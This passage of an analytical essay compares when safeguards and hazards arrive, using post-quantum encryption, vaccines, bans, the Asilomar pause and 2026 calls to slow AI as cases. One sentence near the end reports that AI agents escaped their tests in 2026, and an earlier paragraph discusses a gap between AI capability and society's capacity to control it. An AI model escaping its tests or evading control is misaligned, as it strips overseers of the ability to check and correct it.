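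The stages can be many years apart. Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case occurred 181 years later. The locks on American nuclear weapons already existed in some form when Kennedy ordered them in 1962, but installing them took about fourteen years. Sandberg uses the locks to illustrate a rule among security engineers that protection should be built in from the start rather than added later. A safety technology added late often achieves little, because the project and its organisation have already taken shape without it.

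A safeguard can also lapse after it arrives. Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination once the disease was gone, so most people alive today have never had the vaccine. If someone released the virus now, doctors would have a proven vaccine and some stockpiles, but they would have to deploy it again.

### When the hazard arrives

A hazard arrives when someone who would cause harm with the technology first obtains it, which may be long after it is invented. For code-breaking quantum computers, that is when a hostile government or a criminal group first builds, buys or steals one.

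Outsiders may not know when a technology first arrives. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the same encryption system that three researchers at MIT published in 1977 as RSA. The British government kept his work secret until 1997. Before that, anyone dating the technology from public sources would have placed its invention four years too late.

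In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) expect something similar with quantum computers. Most of them work at Google, which is building such machines. They think developers will become more secretive as they get close to a machine that can break codes, and that latecomers may catch up quickly, perhaps with stolen designs. The first sign of such a machine might be unexplained thefts of cryptocurrency rather than an announcement.

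The date the hazard arrives also depends on whose secrets are at stake. Americans might not count a machine at the US National Security Agency as its arrival, but the governments whose messages the machine could decrypt would.

### What an exposure gap costs

An exposure gap is the time between a hazard's arrival and the arrival of its safeguard. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent in each year of the gap, the chance over three years is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, and over ten years it is 40 per cent. The limit used earlier for reliable governance was 1 per cent in a century, and the risk from this hazard would reach that in about ten weeks.

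Measuring the gap as a length of time makes these calculations possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* instead defines a "capability-control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them. Neither capability nor control has an agreed unit, as the paper acknowledges, so estimating the chance of disaster from the difference requires further assumptions. An exposure gap is easier to use, although people still have to agree on when a safeguard is widespread enough to count.

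### A simple model of the race

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that neither the safeguard nor the hazard has arrived, and that they arrive independently at constant yearly rates *s* and *h*. A rate of 0.1 means an average wait of ten years. The chance that the safeguard comes first is

*s*/(*s* + *h*).

The hazard comes first with chance *h*/(*s* + *h*), and the world then waits another 1/*s* years on average for the safeguard. Counting the gap as zero when the safeguard wins, the expected exposure gap is therefore

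*h*/(*s*(*s* + *h*)).

The model can also give the chance of a catastrophe before the safeguard arrives. If catastrophes happen during the gap at a constant yearly rate *c*, this chance is *h*/(*s* + *h*) multiplied by *c*/(*c* + *s*). The last column of the table uses a *c* of 0.05.

| | *s* | *h* | Chance that the safeguard comes first | Expected exposure gap | Chance of catastrophe before the safeguard |
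|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/2 | 5 years | 17% |
| Safeguard twice as fast | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2/3 | 1.7 years | 7% |
| Hazard half as fast | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2/3 | 3.3 years | 11% |

Doubling the safeguard's rate improves its odds of arriving first as much as halving the hazard's rate does, because those odds depend only on the ratio of the two rates. But doubling the safeguard's rate also helps if the hazard arrives first, because the average wait for the safeguard is then five years instead of ten. This is a reason to prefer speeding up safeguards when both options are equally difficult, but they may not be. Slowing a hazard that depends on one large factory could be much easier than doubling the speed of a safeguard that millions of people have to install.

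Constant rates are an unrealistic assumption for most safeguards, because they imply that an untested safeguard could arrive tomorrow and that ten years of work bring it no closer. Suppose instead that the safeguard takes exactly ten years, while the hazard still has a rate of 0.1. The average waits are the same as at the starting point, but the safeguard's chance of coming first falls from 50 to 37 per cent. The expected gap also falls, from 5 years to 3.7, because the safeguard can no longer arrive more than ten years after the hazard.

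A safeguard's arrival is rarely independent of the hazard's. On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed one executive order to speed up the US government's move to quantum-safe encryption and another to promote quantum computing, according to HSToday's *White House Executive Orders Accelerate U.S. Push Toward Quantum Readiness*. Progress on a hazard can also frighten people into hurrying the safeguard, which helps because the safeguard speeds up when it is most needed. Research that advances both at once may not change which arrives first.

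The model also gives each technology a single date, but in reality protection spreads gradually, the dangerous technology reaches more holders, and safeguards lapse. It counts a safeguard that arrives one day before the hazard as a complete success, although for some hazards the safeguard would need to arrive years earlier.

### How a quantum computer breaks encryption

Encryption is such a case. *Key establishment* lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, even if someone is listening. A *digital signature* shows who sent a message or software update and that nobody has changed it. Most systems for doing these things rely on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse.

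In RSA, for instance, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard. The common version, RSA-2048, uses a product of 2,048 binary digits. The best known method of breaking it with an ordinary computer takes about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need more than 150 million years to do that many.

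In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a shortcut for factoring numbers on a quantum computer. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has a length of four. Half of four is two, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50, which share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, and these are its prime factors. For a number as large as those used in RSA, an ordinary computer has no fast way to find the length of the pattern. A quantum computer can process many powers together and make their wave-like states interfere so that the length stands out.

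Shor's method also breaks *elliptic-curve cryptography*, a newer system whose keys are much shorter. Short keys are convenient for phones and bank cards, but a smaller quantum computer can break them.

Such a computer must perform billions of operations without an error. Its basic units, called *physical qubits*, make mistakes far too often for that, so engineers must combine many of them into each reliable *logical qubit*. This is the main reason nobody is known to have broken RSA-2048 more than thirty years after Shor showed how.

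### Mosca's inequality

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether people are changing their encryption soon enough. Let *x* be the number of years that secrets have to last, *y* the number of years that the migration to new encryption will take, and *z* the number of years until an attacker has a capable quantum computer. There is trouble if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them later, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later". The last message sent under the old encryption will be sent in *y* years and must stay secret for *x* years after that. If a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives before those *x* + *y* years have passed, anyone who recorded the message can read it while it still matters.

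Suppose the machine arrives in 2035 and some medical records have to stay private for ten years. Those records needed the new encryption from 2025. If the migration took five years, it should have started in 2020, four years before the US government published its first standards for such encryption. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), one of the two orders of 22 June, warns of adversaries "collecting United States information now, and decrypting it later".

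Once an attacker has a copy of a message, no later safeguard can protect that copy, because the sender can't recall it or encrypt it again. Responsible governance of quantum computers could still help by keeping them away from people who hold such copies, but it would have to work until the messages no longer needed to be secret.

Signatures are different because a forger needs the quantum computer before the victim checks the signature, so recording old signatures usually doesn't help an attacker. For signatures, *x* is close to zero, and the migration only has to finish before the quantum computer arrives. The exceptions are devices such as satellites and industrial controllers, which may accept software signed with an old key for decades. Unless someone can update or replace these devices, *y* has to include their working lives.

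### From an idea to a standard

In 1978 Robert McEliece published an encryption system based on error-correcting codes, and Shor's method does not break it. Few people used it, mainly because its keys were enormous and RSA seemed safe. In terms of the six stages, quantum-resistant encryption had been conceived sixteen years before anyone knew it was needed, but this made almost no difference to how many messages it protected.

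Showing that such a system works is difficult because nobody can prove that no clever attack exists, so cryptographers publish a system and invite others to break it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a public selection of this kind from 2016 to 2024, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration*. One candidate, SIKE, was still being considered in 2022 when two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium broke it in 62 minutes on an ordinary computer, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*

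If governments had rushed SIKE into use, they would have replaced a system that might someday fail with one that has since been broken. NIST's eight-year selection process was therefore useful, even though it also gave attackers eight more years to record encrypted traffic.

In August 2024, NIST published three standards, FIPS 203 for key establishment and FIPS 204 and 205 for signatures. It is still searching for additional signature systems and reported on the second round of that search in May 2026, according to its list of publications, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

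Because a new system might prove weak, NIST also lets agencies use a hybrid, which encrypts particularly sensitive data with both old and new methods, so an attacker has to break both. Hybrids need more computing power, according to Coker's *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (2026). Another precaution is *crypto-agility*, designing software so that its owner can change the encryption method without rewriting everything else. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* describes how programs can request encryption while a central policy sets the method. Crypto-agility belongs to the sixth stage, maintenance, and would make the next migration much shorter than this one.

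### How large a machine an attacker needs

The most uncertain number in Mosca's inequality is *z*. It depends on how fast quantum computers grow and how large they must be, and the required size has fallen quickly.

In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. According to *Brace for impact* (2025), an estimate Gidney published in May 2025 brought this below a million qubits, and a design called Pinnacle then brought it below 100,000. In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues published an estimate for elliptic curves, as did Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, whose design uses single atoms held in place by lasers. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) published another estimate in October, in *Shor's algorithm compiled on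 cat qubits*. A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit with strong built-in protection against *bit flips*, one of the two main kinds of error.

| Estimate | System broken | Physical qubits | Running time | What engineers still have to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | About 20 million | 8 hours | Millions of qubits about as good as today's best |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | About a week | Up to a million such qubits |
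| Pinnacle, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Links from each qubit to ten others |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | About 20 minutes | Hundreds of thousands of qubits about as good as today's best |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 10,000 to 26,000 | 10 days at best | Thousands of atoms computing together, with faster error checks |
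| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Qubits that go about 100 years between bit flips |

The designs in this table with the fewest qubits generally require more of each one, so the figures of 20 million and 10,000 are not directly comparable. Nobody has measured a cat qubit that lasts close to 100 years between bit flips. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that a machine whose cat qubits last one hour would need about 45,000 of them. Babbush and colleagues think that half a million ordinary qubits may be easier to build than a much smaller machine with Pinnacle's complicated links. Many of the researchers also work for companies building the kind of machine they describe, such as Alice & Bob for cat qubits and Oratomic for atoms, and these companies benefit if their designs look close to success.

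Gidney's two figures are the fairest to compare because they concern the same key and similar hardware. The requirement fell about twentyfold in six years, and the drop did not depend on better qubits. Anyone who had estimated *z* in 2019 from the growth of quantum computers alone would have set the date too late, because the requirement was falling as the computers grew.

Quantum computing still has a long way to go. Cain and colleagues write that the most advanced processors have at most a few hundred physical qubits. Other researchers have held 6,100 atoms in an array suitable for computing, but have not yet computed with them.

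The hazard may also arrive on different dates for different targets. A machine that takes ten days to break a key is fast enough to read recorded messages but far too slow to intercept a bitcoin payment, which is usually permanently recorded within about ten minutes. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a fast superconducting machine could do part of the work in advance and then break a key in about nine minutes. Under ideal conditions, it would steal a bitcoin payment in about 41 per cent of attempts. Against Litecoin, a similar currency that records payments every two and a half minutes, its success rate would be less than 3 per cent.

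### Waiting for a warning

Babbush and colleagues argue strongly against waiting for a quantum computer to break a small key before spending money on replacing the large ones. They expect progress to come in jumps, as engineers solve one obstacle to scaling after another. If engineers solve the last obstacle before anyone breaks a 32-bit elliptic-curve key, a 256-bit key could be broken soon after it. By the time someone publicly breaks the small key, it might then be too late to replace the large ones in time.

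Pappalardo and colleagues propose their own milestone: breaking an older 512-bit system, which their design could do with 6,656 cat qubits. This would be useful for comparing machines, but their figures support the case against waiting. A machine that reached the milestone would already have almost 30 per cent of the qubits needed to break RSA-2048, although its qubits could be much less stable than that task requires.

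Researchers can warn people without a demonstration, but publishing an improved attack also helps attackers. Babbush and colleagues tried to avoid this by publishing the size of the machine needed while keeping the detailed design of their attack secret. They added a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets others check, without seeing the design, that it has the stated size for the part of the calculation that needs the most computation. They wanted to speed up the safeguard without bringing the hazard closer. Keeping the design secret may not delay the hazard much, since other groups can find similar improvements and publish them in full.

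### Deadlines and actual use

Governments have made their deadlines earlier. In 2022 the US government aimed to reduce the risk as far as feasible by 2035. The June 2026 order requires federal agencies to use quantum-resistant key establishment in their most important systems by the end of 2030, and quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. The rest should follow by 2035, according to FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that 2031 was "way too late."

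The European Union wants its critical infrastructure to switch to post-quantum cryptography by 2030, Techzine reports. Australia plans to complete its whole transition by then, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, have set 2029 as their target.

Mosca's inequality shows what the American deadline implies. If an agency sends a message under the old encryption on the last day of 2030, and it has to stay secret for ten years, the agency is relying on no adversary having a capable machine before the end of 2040. Coker reports a warning from Microsoft and other companies that such machines could appear within five years, by late 2031. If they did, an adversary could read the message about nine years too early. Microsoft is forecasting partly from its own hardware,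 and some physicists have disputed its evidence for earlier hardware of the same type, so 2031 is best treated as a pessimistic case. But even a 10 per cent chance of it would be a large risk to take with secrets whose exposure could cost lives.

A deadline is also only a plan, and the nuclear locks took about twelve years longer than planned.

Use of quantum-resistant key establishment is further along than the deadlines suggest, but use of quantum-resistant signatures has hardly started. In October 2025, Cloudflare reported that more than half of the web traffic it received from people, as opposed to automated programs, used quantum-resistant key establishment. Browser makers had switched it on for most of these people. Attackers who record such traffic should gain much less from it. Public websites, however, were still proving their identity with RSA or elliptic-curve signatures.

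Cloudflare's figure covers only web traffic on one network. It is weak evidence about connections inside banks, hospitals and ministries, which may run on older equipment. Attackers will also choose what to record, so they could still get most of what they want from a government that protects 90 per cent of its messages but not its diplomatic cables.

The safeguard has partly arrived for ordinary browsing, probably before the hazard. For signatures, it is in production but not widely deployed, and it may still arrive in time. It came too late for long-lived secrets that someone recorded before the change, so their safety depends on how long the machines take to build and who gets them.

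### Property that nobody can migrate

Even a complete migration would leave some bitcoins vulnerable to quantum computers. To protect a bitcoin, its owner has to move it to a new kind of address, which requires the old key, and many early owners have died or lost their keys. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins, worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, are both dormant and vulnerable. About 1.7 million bitcoins are at addresses of the oldest type, which display the information that a quantum computer needs to work out the key.

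A better algorithm can't protect these coins, so the remaining choices are about rules. Bitcoin's users could agree to make the coins unspendable, but they find it hard to agree on much smaller changes. Governments could treat the coins like sunken treasure and license companies to recover them, which would at least keep some of the money from criminals. Babbush and colleagues recommend that governments legalise this salvage as a fallback while encouraging users to make the coins unspendable first. Once Bitcoin offers quantum-resistant addresses, owners who still have their keys could avoid both outcomes by moving their coins in time.

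## Why safeguards come late, and how the order can be changed

Quantum-safe encryption came too late to protect some secrets, even though people knew of the danger decades in advance and a browser update could protect millions of users. Most safeguards begin with less warning and take longer to reach the people who need them.

### Dangers that nobody foresees

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, replacing RSA encryption in 1978 would have meant rewriting a few programs, but now it means replacing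 software and equipment worldwide.

The work of the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev is an example of failed foresight. Ufimtsev's *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (1962) showed how to calculate the way an object's edges scatter radio waves, including radar. According to Sandberg, military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret because it seemed to have no significant military or economic value. The US Air Force translated the book in 1971, and engineers at the American company Lockheed then used the method to work out which aircraft shapes would reflect the least radar. According to The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth*, Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret development laboratory, later credited Ufimtsev with the idea behind stealth aircraft.

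The censors' job was to look for military uses, and they still missed this one, partly because the mathematics became much more useful once engineers had computers that could apply it to a whole aircraft. Anyone assessing basic research has the same difficulty, because its effects can depend on technologies that do not exist yet. But one famous mistake doesn't show how often censors are wrong, since people rarely remember the harmless papers they were right to pass.

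Sandberg thinks dangers are easier to foresee when they come from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs before anyone had built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. The steady fall in the cost of reading DNA suggests that keeping a genome private will eventually be almost impossible.

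Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. Genus and Stirling review his work in light of responsible innovation in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His advice suits most inventions, but nobody can recall something like a self-spreading organism after its release, so all the advice can do is rule it out.

### Harm that customers do not see

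Companies may have little reason to prevent even a danger that everyone could foresee. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) describes a *safety loop*, in which customers notice harm and avoid the product, which pushes manufacturers to make it safer. His example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in their first year of service, sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers learned to build much safer jets.

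In this case, government investigation added a lot to market pressure. Two more Comets broke up in the air in 1954, and the British government grounded the fleet. Government engineers put a fuselage in a tank of water and pressurised it repeatedly until the metal cracked, and a public inquiry then made the cause known to every manufacturer. Without that work, rival manufacturers might not have learned why the Comets crashed, even though customers would still have known about the crashes.

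The loop works badly when harm is delayed or hard to measure, or when it falls on people other than the customers. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons. These were much safer in a kitchen, but they damaged the ozone layer, which scientists took decades to discover. No customer could avoid that harm by buying a different refrigerator, so governments had to act by treaty.

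Nielsen points out that Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, after some hesitation supported restricting them. It had started looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and could expect to profit from selling them. This early work on a safeguard made CFCs easier to restrict.

Markets provide even less protection against a global catastrophe. Most of the victims would not be customers, and a company cannot lose more than it owns, however much damage it does. In his earlier notes, Nielsen suggests that general safety taxes could give companies a reason to reduce risks before any harm occurs. But taxing a risk requires measuring it, and hard-to-measure risks are among those that markets handle worst.

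### Safeguards that need the hazard

Researchers sometimes need a dangerous technology to develop protection against it. Virologists usually need a virus, or a close relative, to test a vaccine. AI companies argue that they have to build more capable systems to learn how to make them safe. Nielsen thinks they are right about making a particular system do what people want, but he thinks their approach is likely to be destabilising because it leads to much more capable systems that nobody has made safe.

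Useful research can also produce a hazard by accident. Australian scientists trying to control mice made the mousepox virus far deadlier than they intended, and later work produced a version that killed even vaccinated mice. The mathematician John von Neumann thought this problem was general. In 1955 he wrote that useful and harmful techniques are so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought that military science could be kept secret for perhaps five years, and that any attempt to separate useful subjects from harmful ones would probably fail within ten.

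Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, answers that even a few years could be valuable if AI is about to transform society. Clancy is an economist who wrote the paper while at Open Philanthropy, which funds scientific research. His answer also applies to other safeguards that are nearly ready, such as a change in encryption that has reached its last stage, but much less to safeguards that are only ideas.

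A safeguard that can't be developed without access to the hazard can still arrive first. If a few careful laboratories have a dangerous virus and keep it contained, they can develop a vaccine before anyone hostile obtains the virus. The same reasoning supports giving defenders early access to a dangerous AI system. Researchers can sometimes study a weakened virus or a small AI model instead, although what they learn may not apply to the dangerous version.

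### Deployment is slower than invention

Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the design. Twenty-four years later, only about one American in seven wore one. A safeguard that needs new science may also take a long time to develop, since Clancy estimates that about twenty years usually passed between a scientific discovery and the technologies based on it.

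Attackers need much less deployment than defenders do. Suppose a hazard and its safeguard appear on the same day with one user each, and each doubles its users every year. If one user in a thousand would misuse the hazard, it will probably reach such a person after about ten years, when roughly a thousand people have it. If the safeguard has to reach a million organisations before it works, that takes twenty years. This leaves an exposure gap of ten years, even though both appeared together and spread equally fast.

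### Paying for safeguards sooner

The usual examples of speeding up a technology are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings. Sandberg thinks each probably sped up its technology by a decade or more, but he considers them bad examples because both grew out of rivalry between states and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

Solar power is a more useful case. Governments supported it for decades while it cost far more than power from coal. According to Sandberg, the price of a panel has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled. If *P* is the price at the start, the price after *n* doublings is

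*P* × 0.8^*n*.

Ten doublings of total shipments reduce the price by 89 per cent. A 99 per cent reduction takes about 21 doublings, an increase in total shipments of about two million times.

Early purchases lower the price most, because doubling a small total takes few sales. Suppose a new device for detecting viruses in the air costs $1,000, its makers have sold 1,000 of them, and hospitals will pay only $500. If its price follows the same curve, it will fall to $500 once total sales reach about 8,600. A government that paid the difference on the 7,600 extra devices would spend about $1.1 million, and hospitals could then buy the device without a subsidy.

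This calculation assumes that sales cause the price to fall. But lower prices also increase sales, and research and standardisation help lower prices too. People also wanted the electricity from solar panels for its own sake, an advantage that many safeguards lack.

A guaranteed purchase can help when there are no such buyers. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying poor countries vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Manufacturers received the extra money only if they supplied suitable vaccines at a low long-term price. The United States had used one such vaccine since 2000 and others were far along in development, so this is stronger evidence that a guarantee can speed up production and deployment than that it can speed up invention.

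Research grants are more useful for the early stages. Sandberg observes that the first studies of a new subject often teach researchers the most, while each later discovery takes more and more work. A neglected safeguard can therefore be a good investment, and he thinks unglamorous work is often a good sign. Some ideas also go a long time before anyone takes them up, as McEliece's encryption system did after 1978.

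### Vaccines prepared before the outbreak

COVID-19 vaccines came quickly because much of the work was already done. Researchers studying related coronaviruses had learned how to hold the spike protein, the part of the virus that the vaccines imitate, in the right shape. After Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome in January 2020, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) chose a vaccine design within days. The first volunteer received a dose about nine weeks after the genome was published. Testing and production took most of the rest of the year.

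The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder set up in 2017, wants to prepare in the same way for other virus families. About 25 families include viruses that infect people. Researchers would develop and test a prototype vaccine for each family, then adapt it when a new virus in that family appeared. The coalition aims to have a vaccine ready for first use within 100 days of recognising a new threat, compared with about eleven months for COVID-19.

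A prototype would not remove the later delays. At the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccines came into use, only about one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. Preparation also helps less if a new virus comes from a family nobody has studied, or differs too much from the prototype.

It is also hard to raise money for a disease that has not yet killed anyone. Clancy cites a comparison of 107 categories of disease in which NIH funding roughly matched the number of American deaths. But the NIH institute that works on infectious diseases received two large increases, one in the 1980s because of AIDS and one in the 2000s because of fear of bioterrorism. The second is encouraging because officials acted mainly on a forecast, although the danger was no longer hypothetical by then, since someone had mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001.

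### When one funder is enough

The contraceptive pill is a good example of Sandberg's point that one willing funder can be enough, though it is not a safeguard against catastrophe. In the 1950s, the American heiress Katharine McCormick paid for most of the research while governments and most drug companies avoided the subject.

Having several funders also protects a safeguard if one loses interest. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Other governments and charities can continue similar research, but few could replace that much money.

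One funder may be enough to develop a safeguard but not to deploy it. McCormick could pay for experiments, but no private donor could install new encryption in every bank. The argument also assumes the funder has correctly judged what will reduce risk. Nielsen worries that funders of differential technology development could create more problems than they solve. If only one funder in ten supports a project, the other nine may have noticed a danger.

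### What bans have held back

Societies can also change the order by slowing the hazard. Bans work better when one authority can enforce them, and several of Sandberg's cases show how a government can create such a point of control. In 2006 the United States barred banks and card companies from handling payments to online gambling sites. Some people got around the rule, but it prevented a large market aimed at Americans from growing.

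A company can also be a point of control. Nielsen mentions ASML, a Dutch company with an effective monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced computer chips. Since 2018, the US government has pressed it to limit sales to China. People in the industry have told Nielsen that ASML's technology is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks copying it might take rivals well over a decade.

Restricting funding works less well when there are other sources of money. Having a variety of funders can keep a risky technology going, as well as a safeguard. In 1996 the US Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but private donors and some states paid for the research instead, and it continued in other countries.

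A ban may slow safety research more than it slows the hazard. Laws against recreational drugs greatly reduced scientific research on those drugs, because scientists usually work openly and need grants. Criminals, meanwhile, kept finding new drugs and cheaper ways to make and smuggle them. If governments restricted a dangerous kind of AI in the same way, they would need to make sure safety researchers could still study it.

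Some bans look more successful than they were. A 1977 treaty prohibits using large-scale changes to the weather as a weapon, but nobody has found a militarily useful way to do this. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people. The Red Cross celebrated this as the first ban since 1868 to come before a weapon's use on the battlefield. Few armies seem to have wanted such lasers, though, and several have developed others that dazzle people without blinding them permanently. These cases suggest that governments should act early, before an industry or an army depends on a technology, but we can learn little from them about stopping one that many powerful people already want.

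### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists once delayed their own research while they worked out how to do it safely. By the early 1970s they could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing *recombinant DNA*. In July 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Some would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Others would have added DNA from cancer-causing animal viruses to bacteria that can live in the human gut.

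About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that depended on the estimated danger. Some experiments would need bacteria that were very unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, and nobody had yet made such a strain.

Roy Curtiss and his colleagues at the University of Alabama took more than a year to make such a strain. Theirs needed a nutrient that is scarce outside the laboratory, and bile salts, which are present in the gut, killed it. The NIH rules of 1976 required that no more than one cell in 100 million preserve the added DNA in ordinary conditions outside the laboratory. The rules did not allow these experiments to begin until the safeguard was ready.

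The pause was easier to maintain because few laboratories could do the work, most relied on public money, and companies had little invested in it. The scientists also knew what they were waiting for. But experience soon suggested that the experiments were much less dangerous than many people had feared, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. The episode shows that scientists can delay work they consider hazardous until safeguards are in place, but there is no good evidence that the pause prevented a disaster.

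The pause also bound only people who were willing to cooperate. The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union was expanding its secret weapons programme at the time. If the new methods had been as dangerous as people feared, a pause among open laboratories would have removed only part of the risk.

### The 2026 calls to pace AI

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies called for slower progress in their own field. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of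 AI development*.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already paused some of their work that summer, but they responded to the essay by committing to admit evaluators, not to slow down. Evaluators can find that a system is dangerous, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models. Such a delay can protect people from Meta's mistakes, but not from a less careful company, which may contribute most of the risk.

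President Trump objected for a different reason. He said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press article *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. Many people defend this view by arguing that China would catch up if the United States slowed down. The two governments announced a dialogue on advanced AI in September, but talks are a long way from an agreement on the pace of development.

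Another objection is that a slowdown would benefit the companies already in the lead. Sandberg found that established industries often claim to be protecting the public when they try to restrict competitors. The dairy industry, for example, helped keep margarine illegal in Canada for most of the period from 1886 to 1949. Companies may be right about a danger even when they would profit from restrictions, but that profit is a good reason for someone else to set the terms of a slowdown. Competition law may also prevent rivals from agreeing on a pace by themselves.

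A slowdown might also delay the safeguards, if safety researchers need more capable AI systems to develop them. This is a serious objection to stopping for decades, but a weaker one to a short pause. The agents that escaped their tests in 2026 ran on systems that companies had already built, so researchers have plenty to learn from existing systems before they need more powerful ones.

AI meets only some of Sandberg's conditions for a workable ban. Developers of the most capable systems need huge data centres and advanced chips, which makes restrictions easier to enforce. But the incentives to continue are enormous, and several governments would have to agree. Nielsen adds that small teams can often build systems that outperform today's most advanced ones within a few years. A pause on the largest projects would therefore have a limited effect unless it also restricted what smaller teams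 could do later.

### Does faster science favour defenders?

Some people think faster progress would make the world safer, and Clancy gives a simple model of how it could. Most people do not want to cause mass harm, so the groups that try to are usually small. New technologies are expensive and difficult at first, so large organisations can use them before small groups can. A government can openly recruit thousands of experts to make a vaccine, while a terrorist group has to find a few willing specialists in secret.

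Let *g* be the yearly growth in the number of technological capabilities. A share *s* of them are useful for defence and a share *o* for attack. Large organisations get each one immediately and use it for defence, while small groups get it *T* years later and use it for attack. The ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities in use is then

(*s*/*o*) × (1 + *g*)^*T*.

The ratio rises with *g* because faster growth gives large organisations more new capabilities during the *T* years before small groups catch up. This is true even if science produces more ways to attack than to defend.

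Clancy also considers the possibility that AI gives small groups early access to a share *x* of the capabilities that only large organisations would otherwise have. The ratio then becomes

(*s*/*o*) ÷ [(1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)^*T* + *x*].

Clancy's printed version ends in 1 instead of *x*, but *x* follows from his definitions. The table assumes that *s* is half of *o*, so that science produces twice as many ways to attack as to defend. That ratio and the other numbers are only illustrative.

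| Growth per year | Delay for small groups | Share that AI gives them early | Defensive capabilities per offensive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 years | None | 0.74 |
| 4% | 20 years | None | 1.10 |
| 4% | 10 years | None | 0.74 |
| 2% | 20 years | Half | 0.60 |
| 4% | 20 years | Half | 0.69 |

Doubling the speed of science puts defenders ahead in this example, but halving the delay cancels the gain. The delay could well shrink if faster progress makes technologies cheaper and easier to use. AI help for small groups also removes most of the benefit. If AI gave these groups everything immediately, the ratio would be 0.5 however fast science moved.

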